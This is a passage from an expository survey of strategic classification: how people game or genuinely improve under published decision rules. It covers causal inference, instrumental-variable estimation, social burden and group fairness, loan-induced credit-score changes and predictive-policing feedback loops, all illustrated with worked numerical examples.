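Their model has no target variable. Instead, the evaluator designates some actions as desirable. In the classroom, this choice depends on another causal belief, that studying leads to learning and cheating does not. But the choice can also depend on values. Efthymiou and colleagues point out that diet and cholesterol both affect the risk of heart disease, yet a doctor may prefer that patients change their diet rather than take cholesterol-lowering drugs with significant side effects. Miller and colleagues' theorem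 applies to the evaluator's causal beliefs, not to such preferences.

Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, do have a target. They assume that a person's quality is a known linear function of her features, only some of which the designer can see, and they look for the rule that raises average quality the most. Their "gain" corresponds to I(f). The best linear score gives the visible features the same relative weights as the quality function does.

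The designer can find this rule without data about the population. Such data matter for accept-or-reject rules, because only people near the cutoff will move, and the designer has to place the cutoff where it can motivate many of them. But the designer still needs the quality function to know what improves people, since the data only show where they are.

It therefore matters whether those weights are causal or merely predictive. In the earlier model, study raises skill and skill raises contributions. The best prediction of skill gives study and contributions a weight of one half each, but the causal weights are 1 for study and 0 for contributions. Suppose the company can see only contributions and mistakes the predictive weights for causal ones. Under Haghtalab and colleagues' method, it would then reward contributions and expect skill to rise by half a unit for every unit people add. Skill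 would not rise at all, because in their model studying does not make contributing any easier. With the causal weights, the company would see that no linear score based on contributions alone can raise skill.

Haghtalab and colleagues also acknowledge this assumption, writing that in many settings the designer might not know the quality function and might see people's quality only after they respond to a rule.

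### How far the title's claim holds

Miller and colleagues write in their abstract that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement "must inevitably solve a non-trivial causal inference problem". The two papers assume that this problem has already been solved. Both state the assumption openly, though neither describes it in causal terms, so the phrase "in disguise" in Miller and colleagues' title describes the papers' vocabulary better than their methods.

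*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) likewise describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach as assuming that the entire structural causal model is known. It also identifies a causal premise in Hardt and colleagues' 2016 game, but that game is not designed to improve anyone, so the theorem about good incentives does not apply to it.

Miller and colleagues also say that their theorems are "not hardness results per se". The obstacle they identify is missing information, which one experiment may be enough to supply, whereas Hardt and colleagues' NP-hardness result set a limit on computation.

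Later papers describe the theorem in different ways. Podimata calls designing good rules equivalent to identifying the causal model. The theorem proves only that a solver would reveal the arrows, and the converse is false. Suppose that contributions do cause skill in the yes-or-no example, and that a coding test reveals skill exactly. Suppose also that the only people who can change anything are those who contribute and still fail the test, and that all they can do is stop contributing. Whether a rule should reward them for stopping depends on how skilled they would have been without contributing:

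- If contributing never makes anyone worse, none of them would have been skilled without it, so no rule helps.
- If a person's result with contributing is independent of her result without it, 20 percent of them would have been skilled without it, and a rule that rewards stopping raises average skill.

Both possibilities are consistent with the same graph and the same records, so a designer who knows every arrow in the graph can still get the answer wrong. The theorem does support the more modest conclusion of Horowitz and Rosenfeld's *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), that anyone who wants to encourage improvement has to assume something about the causal structure.

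The theorem also assumes a solver that works for every target variable and every cost function. A company has only one of each, so a single successful scheme reveals much less about causal structure. In the earlier example, studying made contributing easier, so scoring contributions alone raised average skill even though contributing taught nobody anything. Someone who saw only the scoring rule and the rise in skill could not tell whether people had learned to program by studying or by contributing.

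For the same reason, the company does not need the whole causal graph to design a rule that works. In that example, it is enough to know that studying raises skill, that contributing does not lower it, and that the cost interaction C₁₂ is negative. Scoring contributions will then raise average skill whether or not people also learn by contributing, so the company does not need to know the direction of the link between contributions and skill. It must still establish that studying raises skill, which it cannot determine from its old records.

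## Learning which features are causal, and what a rule gains by using them

The software company can get this missing evidence from its own filters. Applicants change their features in response to each filter it publishes, and the company can later see how skilled they are. If different applicants face different filters, comparing the groups works like an experiment. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) and *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) use this idea to get around Miller and colleagues' theorem, which applies to designers with only old records and a cost function.

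### Two rules and one effect

Let x be an applicant's contributions and y her later skill, with

x = u + e + a and y = x + 2u

Here u is talent, which the company cannot see, e is chance influences such as spare time, and a is what the applicant adds in response to the filter. Talent and chance are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One more unit of contributions raises skill by 1. One more unit of talent raises skill directly by 2 and also raises contributions.

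Suppose the score is a weight times *x*, and adding *a* units to *x* costs an applicant *a*²/2, the kind of cost both papers assume. Each applicant then adds a number of units equal to the weight, so everyone adds 1 when the weight is 1. The covariance of *x* and *y* is 4 and the variance of *x* is 2, so an ordinary regression of *y* on *x* gives a slope of 2, twice the true effect.

The company now tries a weight of 2 on the next group of applicants. Everyone adds 2 units, so average contributions and average skill both rise from 1 to 2. Dividing the change in skill by the change in contributions gives 1, the true effect. Talent cancels out because both groups have the same average talent.

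An ordinary regression still gives 2 within the second group, and about 1.9 on both groups together. The company has to use what it knows about which rule each applicant faced.

Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. Harris and colleagues show that a sequence of published rules can serve as one. Their method regresses the features on the rules' weights, regresses the outcome on the same weights, and divides the second result by the first, with matrices if there are several features. It needs three things to be true:

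- The rules change people's features.
- A rule affects the outcome only through the features in the data.
- The choice of rule has nothing to do with people's hidden traits. This would fail if the company raised the weight because a stronger group was applying.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated university applicants, based on the records of 1,000 real students. In the simulation, high-school grades affected college grades, but scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, did not. Disadvantaged applicants started lower on both and needed more effort to improve. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised college grade average by about 0.05 points, and adding more applicants did not remove the error. The method's estimates converged on the true effects. The simulated applicants knew the rule and responded to it exactly as the model assumes,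 and Harris and colleagues advise checking those assumptions before using the method.

The two-rule calculation can still work when applicants make mistakes, provided that average contributions differ between the groups. But a secret rule would be a poor instrument because people may change their behavior in the wrong direction, as they often did in the Kenyan phone experiment.

### What trial rules cost

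In the example, the typical error of the estimate is √(8/n) when n applicants face each rule, so about 800 per rule are enough for an error of 0.1. If the company thought it unfair to treat people so differently and tried weights of 1 and 1.1 instead, it would need 80,000 per rule for the same precision. Harris and colleagues discuss this trade-off and suggest varying the rule at random around a reasonable one, by an amount acceptable in the setting.

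Part of the burden of a trial falls on the people exposed to it. Under the weight of 2 an applicant spends 2 on effort, compared with 0.5 under the weight of 1. If both groups compete for the same jobs, two equally talented people can get different scores just because they faced different rules. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that decisions become much less accurate during the trials. They also recommend their methods mainly where outcomes arrive quickly, as with short-term creditworthiness, because each new rule can't be evaluated until its results come in. The methods suit hiring poorly, because a company may need years to find out how good an engineer is.

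A further problem in hiring is that the company sees the skill only of the people it hires. Suppose applicants add 1 or 2 units as before, and the company hires everyone whose x is at least 2. The larger weight lets less talented people reach that threshold. Moving from the smaller weight to the larger one raises average contributions among those hired by 0.30 and lowers their average skill by 0.41, so the same division would give about −1.4 as the effect of contributing. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (2023) adds this selection step to the model and allows several decision makers to evaluate the same person.

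### Prediction, better outcomes and true coefficients

A decision maker may not need to know the effect of each feature. Shavit and colleagues distinguish three objectives: predicting outcomes accurately after people respond, raising the average outcome, and estimating the true coefficients. Their example is a car insurer that sees whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively she drives. Of these features, only the licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs, each by 1 per unit.

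Customers can buy a new car, which also makes them drive more defensively to protect it, or learn to ride a motorcycle, which makes them more reckless. If the insurer rewards one feature at a time with a weight of 1, the example's numbers give the following results:

| Feature the insurer rewards | What customers do | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Buy a car; defensive driving rises by 2 | +2 |
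| Driving a minivan | Nothing, since neither action changes it | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Get the licence (+1); defensive driving falls by 2 | −1 |

Minivan driving may still be useful for prediction, because many minivan drivers are careful parents. The licence is the only visible feature that directly affects safety, so it matters for estimating coefficients, but rewarding it makes customers less safe. To improve outcomes, the insurer should reward car ownership, even though it has no direct effect on safety.

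To find the rule that raises outcomes most, Shavit and colleagues have the decision maker publish a neutral rule that ignores every feature, then one rule for each visible feature. The difference in average outcomes between a feature's rule and the neutral rule gives that feature's weight. Here the weights are in the ratio 2 : 0 : −1, so the insurer would reward car ownership and penalise motorcycle licences half as strongly. The insurer does not need to know what actions customers can take or which features it is missing, and it can test all the rules at once on separate groups.

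This can also be used to measure I(f), the average improvement a rule causes, because one group faces a neutral rule while the others choose their own changes.

The same comparison can give the wrong coefficients. Rewarding car ownership raises ownership by 1 and safety by 2, so the instrument calculation would wrongly attribute the gain in safety to owning a car. The calculation requires that rules affect outcomes only through the recorded features, but here customers also changed how they drive. Harris and colleagues note that their method does not work in Shavit and colleagues' model for this reason. They treat hidden traits as fixed, which they think suits university admissions, where family background is hard to change, better than car insurance. Shavit and colleagues' method for estimating coefficients assumes that every relevant feature is visible. In that case, a rule that uses the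 true coefficients as its weights meets all three objectives.

Prediction is the hardest of the three objectives to optimise, since changing the rule changes both the forecasts and the outcomes. Shavit and colleagues split the error into one part from people's original features and another from misjudging the effect of their changes. They find an efficient method for cases where a rule fitted to people who have not responded overestimates the effect of responding. In the contributions example, the best weight differs between objectives even with a single feature. The most accurate prediction after everyone has responded is 2x − 2, but each contribution adds only 1 to skill.

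### Retraining as an accidental experiment

In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) ask whether an institution could learn which features are causal without planning any trials. In their example, student success in a university's records correlates with both high-school grades and the make of car parents drive to a visit day. If the admissions formula rewards expensive cars, applicants rent them. This weakens the correlation between cars and success, so the next formula fitted to the data gives cars less weight.

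Bechavod and colleagues model a university that regularly refits a regression to all its data so far, while each applicant spends a budget on whichever feature raises their score most for its cost. They prove that the regression recovers the true effect of every feature that enough people have changed. The changes have to be real, because a student's cheating in an exam gives no evidence about whether mastering the material leads to success.

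Retraining can also get stuck on a weaker feature. Suppose two features have true effects of 1 and 2, everyone starts with zero of both, and both are equally hard to change. If the first formula gives more weight to the weaker feature, everyone adds one unit of it. Any weight on the other feature then fits the data. A common default is to choose the smallest weights that fit, which sets this one to zero, so nobody ever changes the feature that matters more. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by putting a large weight on features that nobody has changed yet. This is close to a deliberate trial, although they proposed retraining partly because a bank may not want to lend blindly just to learn.

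Their result also holds only if no hidden cause is related to the features. In the contributions example, talent is such a cause, and a company that refitted its rule to each new group would get a slope of 2 every time.

### What changes when people respond

Suppose the company already knows which features are causal and wants accurate decisions. *Causal Strategic Classification*, by Horowitz and Rosenfeld, explains what happens to a rule fitted to old data. In the earlier yes-or-no example, everyone contributes once the company rewards it. If contributing causes skill, 80 percent of contributors are still skilled, as in the old records. Only the inputs have shifted, while the relation between input and outcome is the same, which is called covariate shift. If skill causes contributing, the share of contributors who are skilled drops to 50 percent, so the relation has changed too.

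Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that a rule based only on causal features faces covariate shift alone if those features are independent of the unobserved causes. The contributions example violates this condition because talent affects contributions. Although x causes y, applicants with x = 3 have an average skill of 5 under the weight of 1 and 4 under the weight of 2. Under the weight of 2, more of their contributions are a response to the rule, so their average talent is lower. If talent did not affect contributions, the average skill would be 3 under both weights.

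Non-causal features can still be useful, because they can carry information about hidden causes, and an institution that knows how people respond can work out from old data how the relation between these features and the outcome will change. Causal features can also be hard to use, because people may move to profiles that were rare before, for which the institution has little outcome data. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's learning method uses both kinds of feature, and it can favour rules that move people toward such profiles so that later rounds have better data.

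They tested it on credit-card fraud data, with simulated responses and with outcomes generated by a model they had trained:

| Method | Accuracy | Net improvement in outcomes | Users' welfare (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 0.3% | 0.25 |
| Anticipates gaming only | 78.4% | 0.8% | −0.16 |
| Also anticipates changed outcomes | 86.6% | 10.2% | −0.48 |
| The same, with exploration | 87.8% | 12.2% | −0.65 |

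Welfare here is what users gain from the decisions minus what they spend on adapting. It fell at every step, even as outcomes improved, because more accurate rules made users do more to be accepted.

A method that accounts only for gaming, and so treats true outcomes as fixed, can do another kind of harm. In a test on spam data, Horowitz and Rosenfeld made one feature beneficial up to a point and harmful beyond it. A method of this kind pushed 7.2 percent of users from a good true label to a bad one. Its estimated accuracy was 91 percent, but its actual accuracy was 84 percent. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's own method did better but needs a list of which features are causal. Errors in the list reduced its accuracy gradually, while dropping the mislabelled features reduced it sharply.

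### When causal features are enough

In some conditions a rule can ignore non-causal features and make no mistakes at all. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, derive such a result for a model with causal features, non-causal features, which they call spurious, and a hidden variable that influences both the outcome and the spurious features. They assume that:

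- the causal features and the hidden variable fully determine the outcome, with no randomness;
- the score that determines the outcome varies continuously with the causal features, and moving them in the favourable direction never lowers it, whatever the hidden variable;
- the hidden variable can tip the outcome only in a limited region, and everyone there can escape it with a change of bounded size that guarantees a good outcome;
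- the cost of a change is the distance moved, and acceptance is worth enough to pay for the escape.

For example, suppose an applicant is skilled if her weekly hours of study, plus 2 if she is talented, total at least 5. Everyone who studies 5 hours or more is skilled, and nobody who studies less than 3 is. Between 3 and 5 hours, skill depends on talent, which the company cannot see. The company requires 5 hours of study, and applicants will add up to 2 hours to be accepted. Everyone between 3 and 5 therefore studies 5 hours, becomes skilled if she was not already, and gets the job. Everyone below 3 does not study more and is correctly rejected.

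If acceptance became more valuable, people who study 1 or 2 hours would also move up to 5 and become skilled, so the rule would still make no errors. A rule that also rewarded contributions that teach nothing would let some of these people get the job without learning. But if acceptance were worth only 1 extra hour of study, the company would wrongly reject talented people who study between 3 and 4 hours. The error rate also leaves out the effort applicants make, since a talented applicant who studies 3 hours is already skilled but has to study 2 more to get the job.

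Góis and colleagues then allow randomness in the outcome, so that the hidden variable matters everywhere. They consider forecasts fitted to data from before people respond, and measure error with cross-entropy, which penalises a forecast more heavily the more confidently it is wrong. The error after people respond has three parts:

- Incomplete-information error arises because the features do not fully reveal the hidden variable.
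- Transfer error arises when the best forecast for the old data is no longer the best for the new data.
- The remaining error is the randomness of the outcome itself.

The best forecast from causal features alone has no transfer error, and its incomplete-information error is at most the entropy of the hidden variable, a measure of how uncertain that variable is. Adding spurious features can reduce the incomplete-information error, but the transfer error then has no upper limit. This is a worst-case comparison, and a forecast that uses all the features may well be better if people barely respond. The comparison also assumes that the hidden variable is unrelated to the causal features, which was not true in the contributions example.

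### Whether users gain too

Góis and colleagues also ask whether users benefit when an institution starts to anticipate their responses. If users care only about being accepted and the cost of adapting, the answer is no. Under their assumptions the institution becomes stricter and users lose on average. But a false acceptance can hurt the person who gets it, for instance if a borrower receives a mortgage she cannot repay and loses the house. Let δ be the value of acceptance and δ₂ the later loss from a false one. Users then gain on average only if

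δ₂ > [c + δ·(P(lost) + P(stopped))] / [P(improved) + P(stopped)]

where c is the average extra cost of adapting and the other terms are shares of the population. P(improved) counts people who used to game the rule and now truly improve. P(stopped) counts people the old rule accepted wrongly and the new one rightly rejects, and P(lost) those whom the old rule accepted rightly and the new one rejects. With invented values of 1 for δ, 0.1 for c, and shares of 20, 10 and 5 percent in that order, δ₂ has to exceed 0.83. So users can gain even if a false acceptance costs them less than an acceptance is worth.

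This qualifies Milli and colleagues' finding that strategic classification imposes a social cost. They assumed that features have no effect on outcomes. The answer still depends on what happens after a false acceptance. If an unskilled engineer keeps her job and suffers no consequences, δ₂ is zero and the short-run result applies.

The experiments test the mathematics more than its relevance to real institutions. Góis and colleagues simulated data from their own causal graph, with one causal feature, one spurious feature and a hidden variable that is either 0 or 1. They searched a grid of linear rules for the most accurate one. As acceptance became more valuable, the best rule put less weight on the spurious feature, and eventually none. Rules that used only the causal feature also held up when people were more motivated than expected. Another test used real data for the observed features,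 but everything else was synthetic. Góis and colleagues assume that the hidden variable matters only in a limited region. They name this as a limitation, and whether it holds in lending or hiring remains open. For institutions that value finding good candidates more than correctly rejecting bad ones, they rely on simulations and an example.

### Why strict rules do well when people truly improve

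Real improvement makes the company's task easier. In the earlier example with 100 applicants, each willing to add up to 19 contributions, the company wanted to accept those above 40 and had to set its cutoff at 60 to offset gaming. If anyone who gets above 40 really becomes a good engineer, every cutoff from 41 to 60 makes no errors, because all the good engineers can reach it and everyone who reaches it is good. With a cutoff of 40, the company wrongly accepts 20 people who end up with exactly 40 contributions, one short of the standard.

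*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) develops a theory of learning from this asymmetry. It builds on a model that Attias and others introduced the same year, in which each person can move to certain other profiles and the true label depends only on the profile she ends up with. A wrongly rejected person can often correct the mistake by moving to an accepted profile, whereas a wrongly accepted profile attracts other people.

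Sharma and Sun characterise exactly which families of rules an institution can learn, whatever moves people can make, when it must choose a rule from the family and one rule in the family is perfectly accurate. The family must have finite VC dimension, a standard limit on its flexibility. For every sample that includes at least one unqualified person, it must also contain a strictest rule that fits the sample, meaning that every other fitting rule accepts all the profiles this one accepts. If the rules are cutoffs on a single score, the strictest fitting rule sets the cutoff at the lowest score of any qualified person in the sample.

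If the institution may use any rule, a very crude one can work, which is to accept only profiles that belonged to a qualified person in the sample. Suppose people can move a distance r, and 100 balls of radius r/2 cover all qualified people, with at least 1 percent of them in each ball. About 760 qualified examples are then enough to have, with 95 percent probability, one in every ball. Every qualified person can then reach an accepted profile, and nobody is wrongly accepted because every accepted profile is a qualified one. This rule's error never rises as people become able to move further, whereas in a model of pure gaming more movement generally increases error.

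Labels in the sample can be wrong, as when a weak student happens to revise exactly the topics on the exam. A rule can then no longer safely accept every profile that once succeeded. Sharma and Sun find rules that still reach the lowest possible error for linear classifiers, given limits on the noise and on the distribution of features.

These results do not count people's effort as an error. A stricter cutoff can also lead to less improvement. In the 100-applicant example, 19 people become good engineers with a cutoff of 41 and none do with a cutoff of 60, although both cutoffs are perfectly accurate. The model also assumes that every change of profile is genuine. It has the same structure as the "true qualification function" in earlier work, so an applicant who copied someone else's code would count as having learned from it.

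*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) treats improvement as a change in the probability of a good outcome rather than a certainty. It assumes that a person who moves to a new profile has the same chance of a good outcome as people who had that profile originally. For a single feature, the paper proves that the most accurate cutoff lies between the one for people who do not respond and the one for people who only game. It also shows that if the institution cannot estimate the probabilities well, the gaming-proof rule is a better substitute than the rule that ignores responses. This is another argument for strictness, but it depends on the relation between features and outcomes staying the same when people change their features. Shrivastava and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to sort the features into causal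 and non-causal ones. In the contributions example, their assumption would lead the company to expect 2 units of skill from each added contribution, when it would get 1.

None of these rules can encourage honest effort if gaming is easier than honest effort and a person faces a single test. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, study a series of tests with rising rewards, where people can move up or down a level. Part of a person's real skill carries over to the next test, but gaming has to start again each time. They design a series whose difficulty rises in small steps, so that someone who always works honestly does better in the long run than someone who always games, even though gaming has a lower cost per unit of effort.

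## How decisions change groups over time

In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's test on credit-card data, each gain in accuracy left users worse off on average, but the average does not show which users were harmed. Fairness researchers study how such harms differ between groups. They also follow groups over time, because a decision can change a person's prospects even if she never tries to influence it.

### What a strict rule costs qualified people

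Milli and colleagues call their measure of this cost social burden. It is the average, over people with a good outcome (Y = 1), of the cheapest change that would get them accepted:

B₊(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | Y = 1 ]

A qualified person whom the rule already accepts adds nothing to this average. For other qualified people, the measure counts the cost of gaining acceptance, whether or not they incur it. It therefore still applies if people do not find their best response, which is why Milli and colleagues prefer it to a measure of people's net benefit.

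In the earlier hiring example, 100 applicants have from 1 to 100 contributions, and those with more than 40 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 2 and each extra contribution costs 0.1.

| Published cutoff | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people who have to add contributions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 9 | 0.075 |
| 60 | 0 | 19 | 0.32 |

A cutoff of 50 removes about half of the errors that a cutoff of 60 removes, for less than a quarter of the burden.

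Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for all outcome-monotonic costs, under which only moves to a better expected outcome cost anything. Once people respond, any rule that is more accurate than the best rule for people who don't respond also has a higher social burden. Most earlier work considered only the two ends of this trade-off, but Milli and colleagues think that many institutions should choose a point in between. An aid organisation working after a natural disaster, for example, should not make victims go to great expense to prove their need, but false claims would use up supplies that others need.

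The company also has a strategic reason to stop short of 60. With a cutoff of 50, everyone who started between 31 and 50 ends up with exactly 50 contributions. Ten of these twenty people are good engineers, so once they have made their contributions, the company gains nothing by raising the cutoff. This makes 50 a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In this example, the equilibrium cutoffs range from 50 to 60. Milli and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the equilibria form a range whose top end is the most accurate cutoff. The others are lower, and so easier on qualified people.

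All of this assumes that people's quality is fixed. Milli and colleagues grant that the burden may be acceptable if the rule also leads unqualified people to improve. Góis and colleagues give a condition, based on the harm of a false acceptance, for when users as a whole can gain.

### When one group pays more to adapt

Now suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, A and B, each with the same spread of contributions as before. Members of group B have less free time, so an extra contribution costs them 0.2. At any cutoff, the burden on qualified people in B is twice the burden in A. Milli and colleagues call the difference between the two burdens the social gap. If one group's costs are κ times the other's and their qualified members have the same features, the gap is κ − 1 times the burden on the group with lower costs. The gap therefore grows with the burden when the institution becomes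 stricter. In the example, it is 0.075 at a cutoff of 50 and 0.32 at 60.

Unequal costs also affect who gets the job. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study an institution that knows both groups' costs but has to publish one rule for everyone, because institutions can seldom treat people differently by group, especially if the law protects the group. In the example, a cutoff of 60 is perfect for group A and a cutoff of 50 is perfect for group B. A single cutoff in this range makes ten errors wherever the company puts it:

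- At 50, it wrongly accepts ten people from A.
- At 55, it wrongly accepts five from A and wrongly rejects five from B.
- At 60, it wrongly rejects ten from B.

Each of these errors favours A or hurts B. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds in their model whenever one group's costs are higher. Hardt and colleagues' good results for separable costs therefore depend on everyone facing the same costs. When two groups' costs differ, some error remains even if both meet the same standard of quality.

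Hu and colleagues find that paying part of group B's costs, a natural remedy, can leave both groups worse off. This can happen in the hiring example. Suppose the company considers rejecting a good engineer slightly worse than hiring a poor one, so it has set the cutoff at 50. It then offers to pay half of what group B spends on contributions. Contributions now cost both groups the same, so the company can raise the cutoff to 60 and make no errors.

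| Applicant | Cost to her before the subsidy (cutoff 50) | Cost to her after it (cutoff 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, 41 contributions | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Group B, 49 contributions | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Group B, 55 contributions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Group A, 45 contributions | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Group A, 35 contributions | 1.5, and she gets the job | 0, and she is rejected |

Nobody in either group gains from the subsidy. The company gains if avoiding ten bad hires is worth more to it than the subsidy costs. If the company had to keep the cutoff at 50, the subsidy would help group B, and the company would wrongly accept ten people from each group. Hu and colleagues add that in many such cases everyone would prefer a world in which nobody could change their features. Here, everyone would prefer that world to the one with the subsidy, because the company could use a cutoff of 41 without making mistakes and nobody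 would pay anything.

The costs in these models can include time as well as money. Milli and colleagues cite a study of universities that let professors of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year for family reasons, such as the birth of a child. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew. The suggested explanation is that women still did more of the childcare, so men got more research done during the year.

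### Groups that start from different places

A strict rule can burden one group more even if the same improvement takes everyone the same effort. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer that counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful people writing in their second language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of each group is qualified, and that errors appear in the applications of 10 percent of qualified native speakers, 50 percent of unqualified native speakers, 50 percent of qualified non-native speakers and 90 percent of unqualified non-native speakers. If the groups are equally large and the employer doesn't know who belongs to which, it should estimate a 70 percent chance that an applicant is qualified if the application has no errors, and a 30 percent chance if it has any. The higher estimate goes to 90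 percent of qualified native speakers but only 50 percent of qualified non-native speakers.

Milli and colleagues prove that if qualified members of one group tend to have lower estimates in this way, the social gap is positive and grows as the cutoff rises. The proof needs a condition on costs, which holds when cost is proportional to the amount of improvement.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When the researchers raised the cutoff for a loan, the gap in burden between black and white borrowers grew at every cost per point they tried. The difference in scores comes from the data, but they had to assume the costs because the data do not include the cost of raising a score. Jagadeesan and colleagues found no spike in credit scores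 at a common cutoff, but this does not contradict the result, because social burden counts the cost of reaching the cutoff even for people who never try.

### What a loan does to a credit score

In the models so far, the harm comes from what people have to do before a decision, but a decision can also change people afterwards. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends to people whose credit scores are above a cutoff. A borrower's score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. People who get no loan keep their old score.

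Let ρ(x) be the probability that someone with score x repays. In their experiment, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150, so a loan changes her score on average by

Δ(x) = 75·ρ(x) − 150·(1 − ρ(x))

A borrower's score is expected to rise only if she repays with a probability above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank expects a profit only from borrowers who repay with a probability above 80 percent. A bank that cares only about profit therefore never lends to anyone whose score it expects to fall. Liu and colleagues assume that banks in general are at least this cautious, since a bank loses the whole amount when a borrower defaults and earns only interest when she repays.

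Liu and colleagues average these changes over a whole group to get the outcome curve, which plots the change in the group's mean score against the share of the group that gets loans. The table below divides an invented group A into five equal bands. The bank lends to the best band first, and the last column gives the curve.

| Probability of repaying | Average change in a borrower's score | Bank's profit per loan | Share of group A with loans | Change in group A's mean score |
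|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | 40% | +12 |
| 60% | −15 | −1 | 60% | +9 |
| 40% | −60 | −2 | 80% | −3 |
| 20% | −105 | −3 | 100% | −24 |

The curve rises to a peak at 40 percent and then falls. It drops below zero somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and lending beyond that point leaves the group with lower scores than if the bank had made no loans.

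Without regulation, the bank lends to 20 percent of group A. Group B is better off, with 80 percent of its members having a 90 percent probability of repaying and the rest a 40 percent probability. The bank lends to 80 percent of group B. If a regulator requires demographic parity, which means equal lending rates in both groups, the bank can lend to more of group A, fewer of group B, or both. It chooses the option that costs least, which depends on the sizes of the groups.

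| Group A's share of the population | Common lending rate | Change in group A's mean score | Compared with no requirement (+10.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | +12 | Better |
| 25% | 60% | +9 | Worse, though scores still rise |
| 18% | 80% | −3 | Scores fall |

If A is small, the bank loses less by making a few bad loans to its members than by giving up many profitable loans to B. The bank then lends heavily in A, including to people who will probably default. Liu and colleagues prove that equal lending rates can help the group they favour or harm it in this way, and that the danger is greatest for small groups.

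Liu and colleagues also study equal opportunity, which requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people *who would repay* in each group. In the example with A at 18 percent, the bank would lend to 60 percent of A and about 70 percent of B, and A's mean score would rise by 9. Equal opportunity is often more cautious than equal lending rates, and they give conditions under which it avoids a fall in scores that equal lending rates would cause. Neither rule is better in every case. If there is great inequality within a group, equal opportunity can require the bank to make fewer loans to that group than it would if it sought only profit.

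### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the same sample of credit scores, which date from 2003 and range from 300 to 850. They divided people into a black group (18 percent of the population) and a white group (82 percent), and estimated repayment rates at each score from the data.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates led to so many loans that the black group's mean score fell. Equal opportunity and pure profit-seeking had similar effects on the black group, and neither lowered its mean score. When a default cost ten times as much, no policy led to enough lending to lower the group's mean score.

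The scores and repayment rates are real, but Liu and colleagues chose the 75- and 150-point score changes and the bank's losses themselves. Nobody followed borrowers to see how a loan affected their scores. A person counts as defaulting if she fell at least 90 days behind on any account within 18 to 24 months. This is a reasonable stand-in for the risk of a new loan, but it does not show whether the same person would have repaid if the bank had lent her more.

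The result also depends on the bank measuring people correctly. If it underestimates a disadvantaged group's scores, it lends too little to that group. Liu and colleagues show that a fairness requirement then helps in a wider range of cases.

They suggest a more direct alternative, in which the bank picks the lending rate that raises the group's mean score most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, it would lend to 40 percent of group A and leave its loans to group B unchanged. The bank would have to know Δ(x), the causal effect of a loan on a borrower's score. Δ(x) is like the effect of a feature on skill in the hiring case, except that the decision itself causes the change, rather than anything the borrower does to influence the decision.

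### Records that confirm an earlier guess

A feedback loop can also arise in the data without changing the people. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and those records determine the next patrols.

Their model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each day works as follows:

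1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to that neighbourhood.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of A-balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes there. Suppose the urn starts with 6 balls for A and 4 for B, perhaps because police patrolled A more in the past, although an officer finds a crime on half of all visits in either place. Five days might go like this:

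| Day | Chance of going to A | Visit | Crime found | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | Yes | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 64% | B | No | 7, 4 |
| 3 | 64% | A | Yes | 8, 4 |
| 4 | 67% | A | No | 8, 4 |
| 5 | 67% | A | Yes | 9, 4 |

The estimate for A is now 69 percent, but the correct figure is 50. This run is not unusual. On the first day, the expected number of new balls is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for A and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for B, so on average new records arrive in the same 6-to-4 ratio as the old ones, and the officer keeps finding evidence for the starting guess.

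In the long run, the share of A-balls settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(6, 4) distribution, which has a mean of 0.6 and depends only on the starting balls. In about three runs out of four, A ends up with more than half of the patrols for good. If the officer had chosen a neighbourhood by tossing a fair coin each day, the records would have converged on the correct answer.

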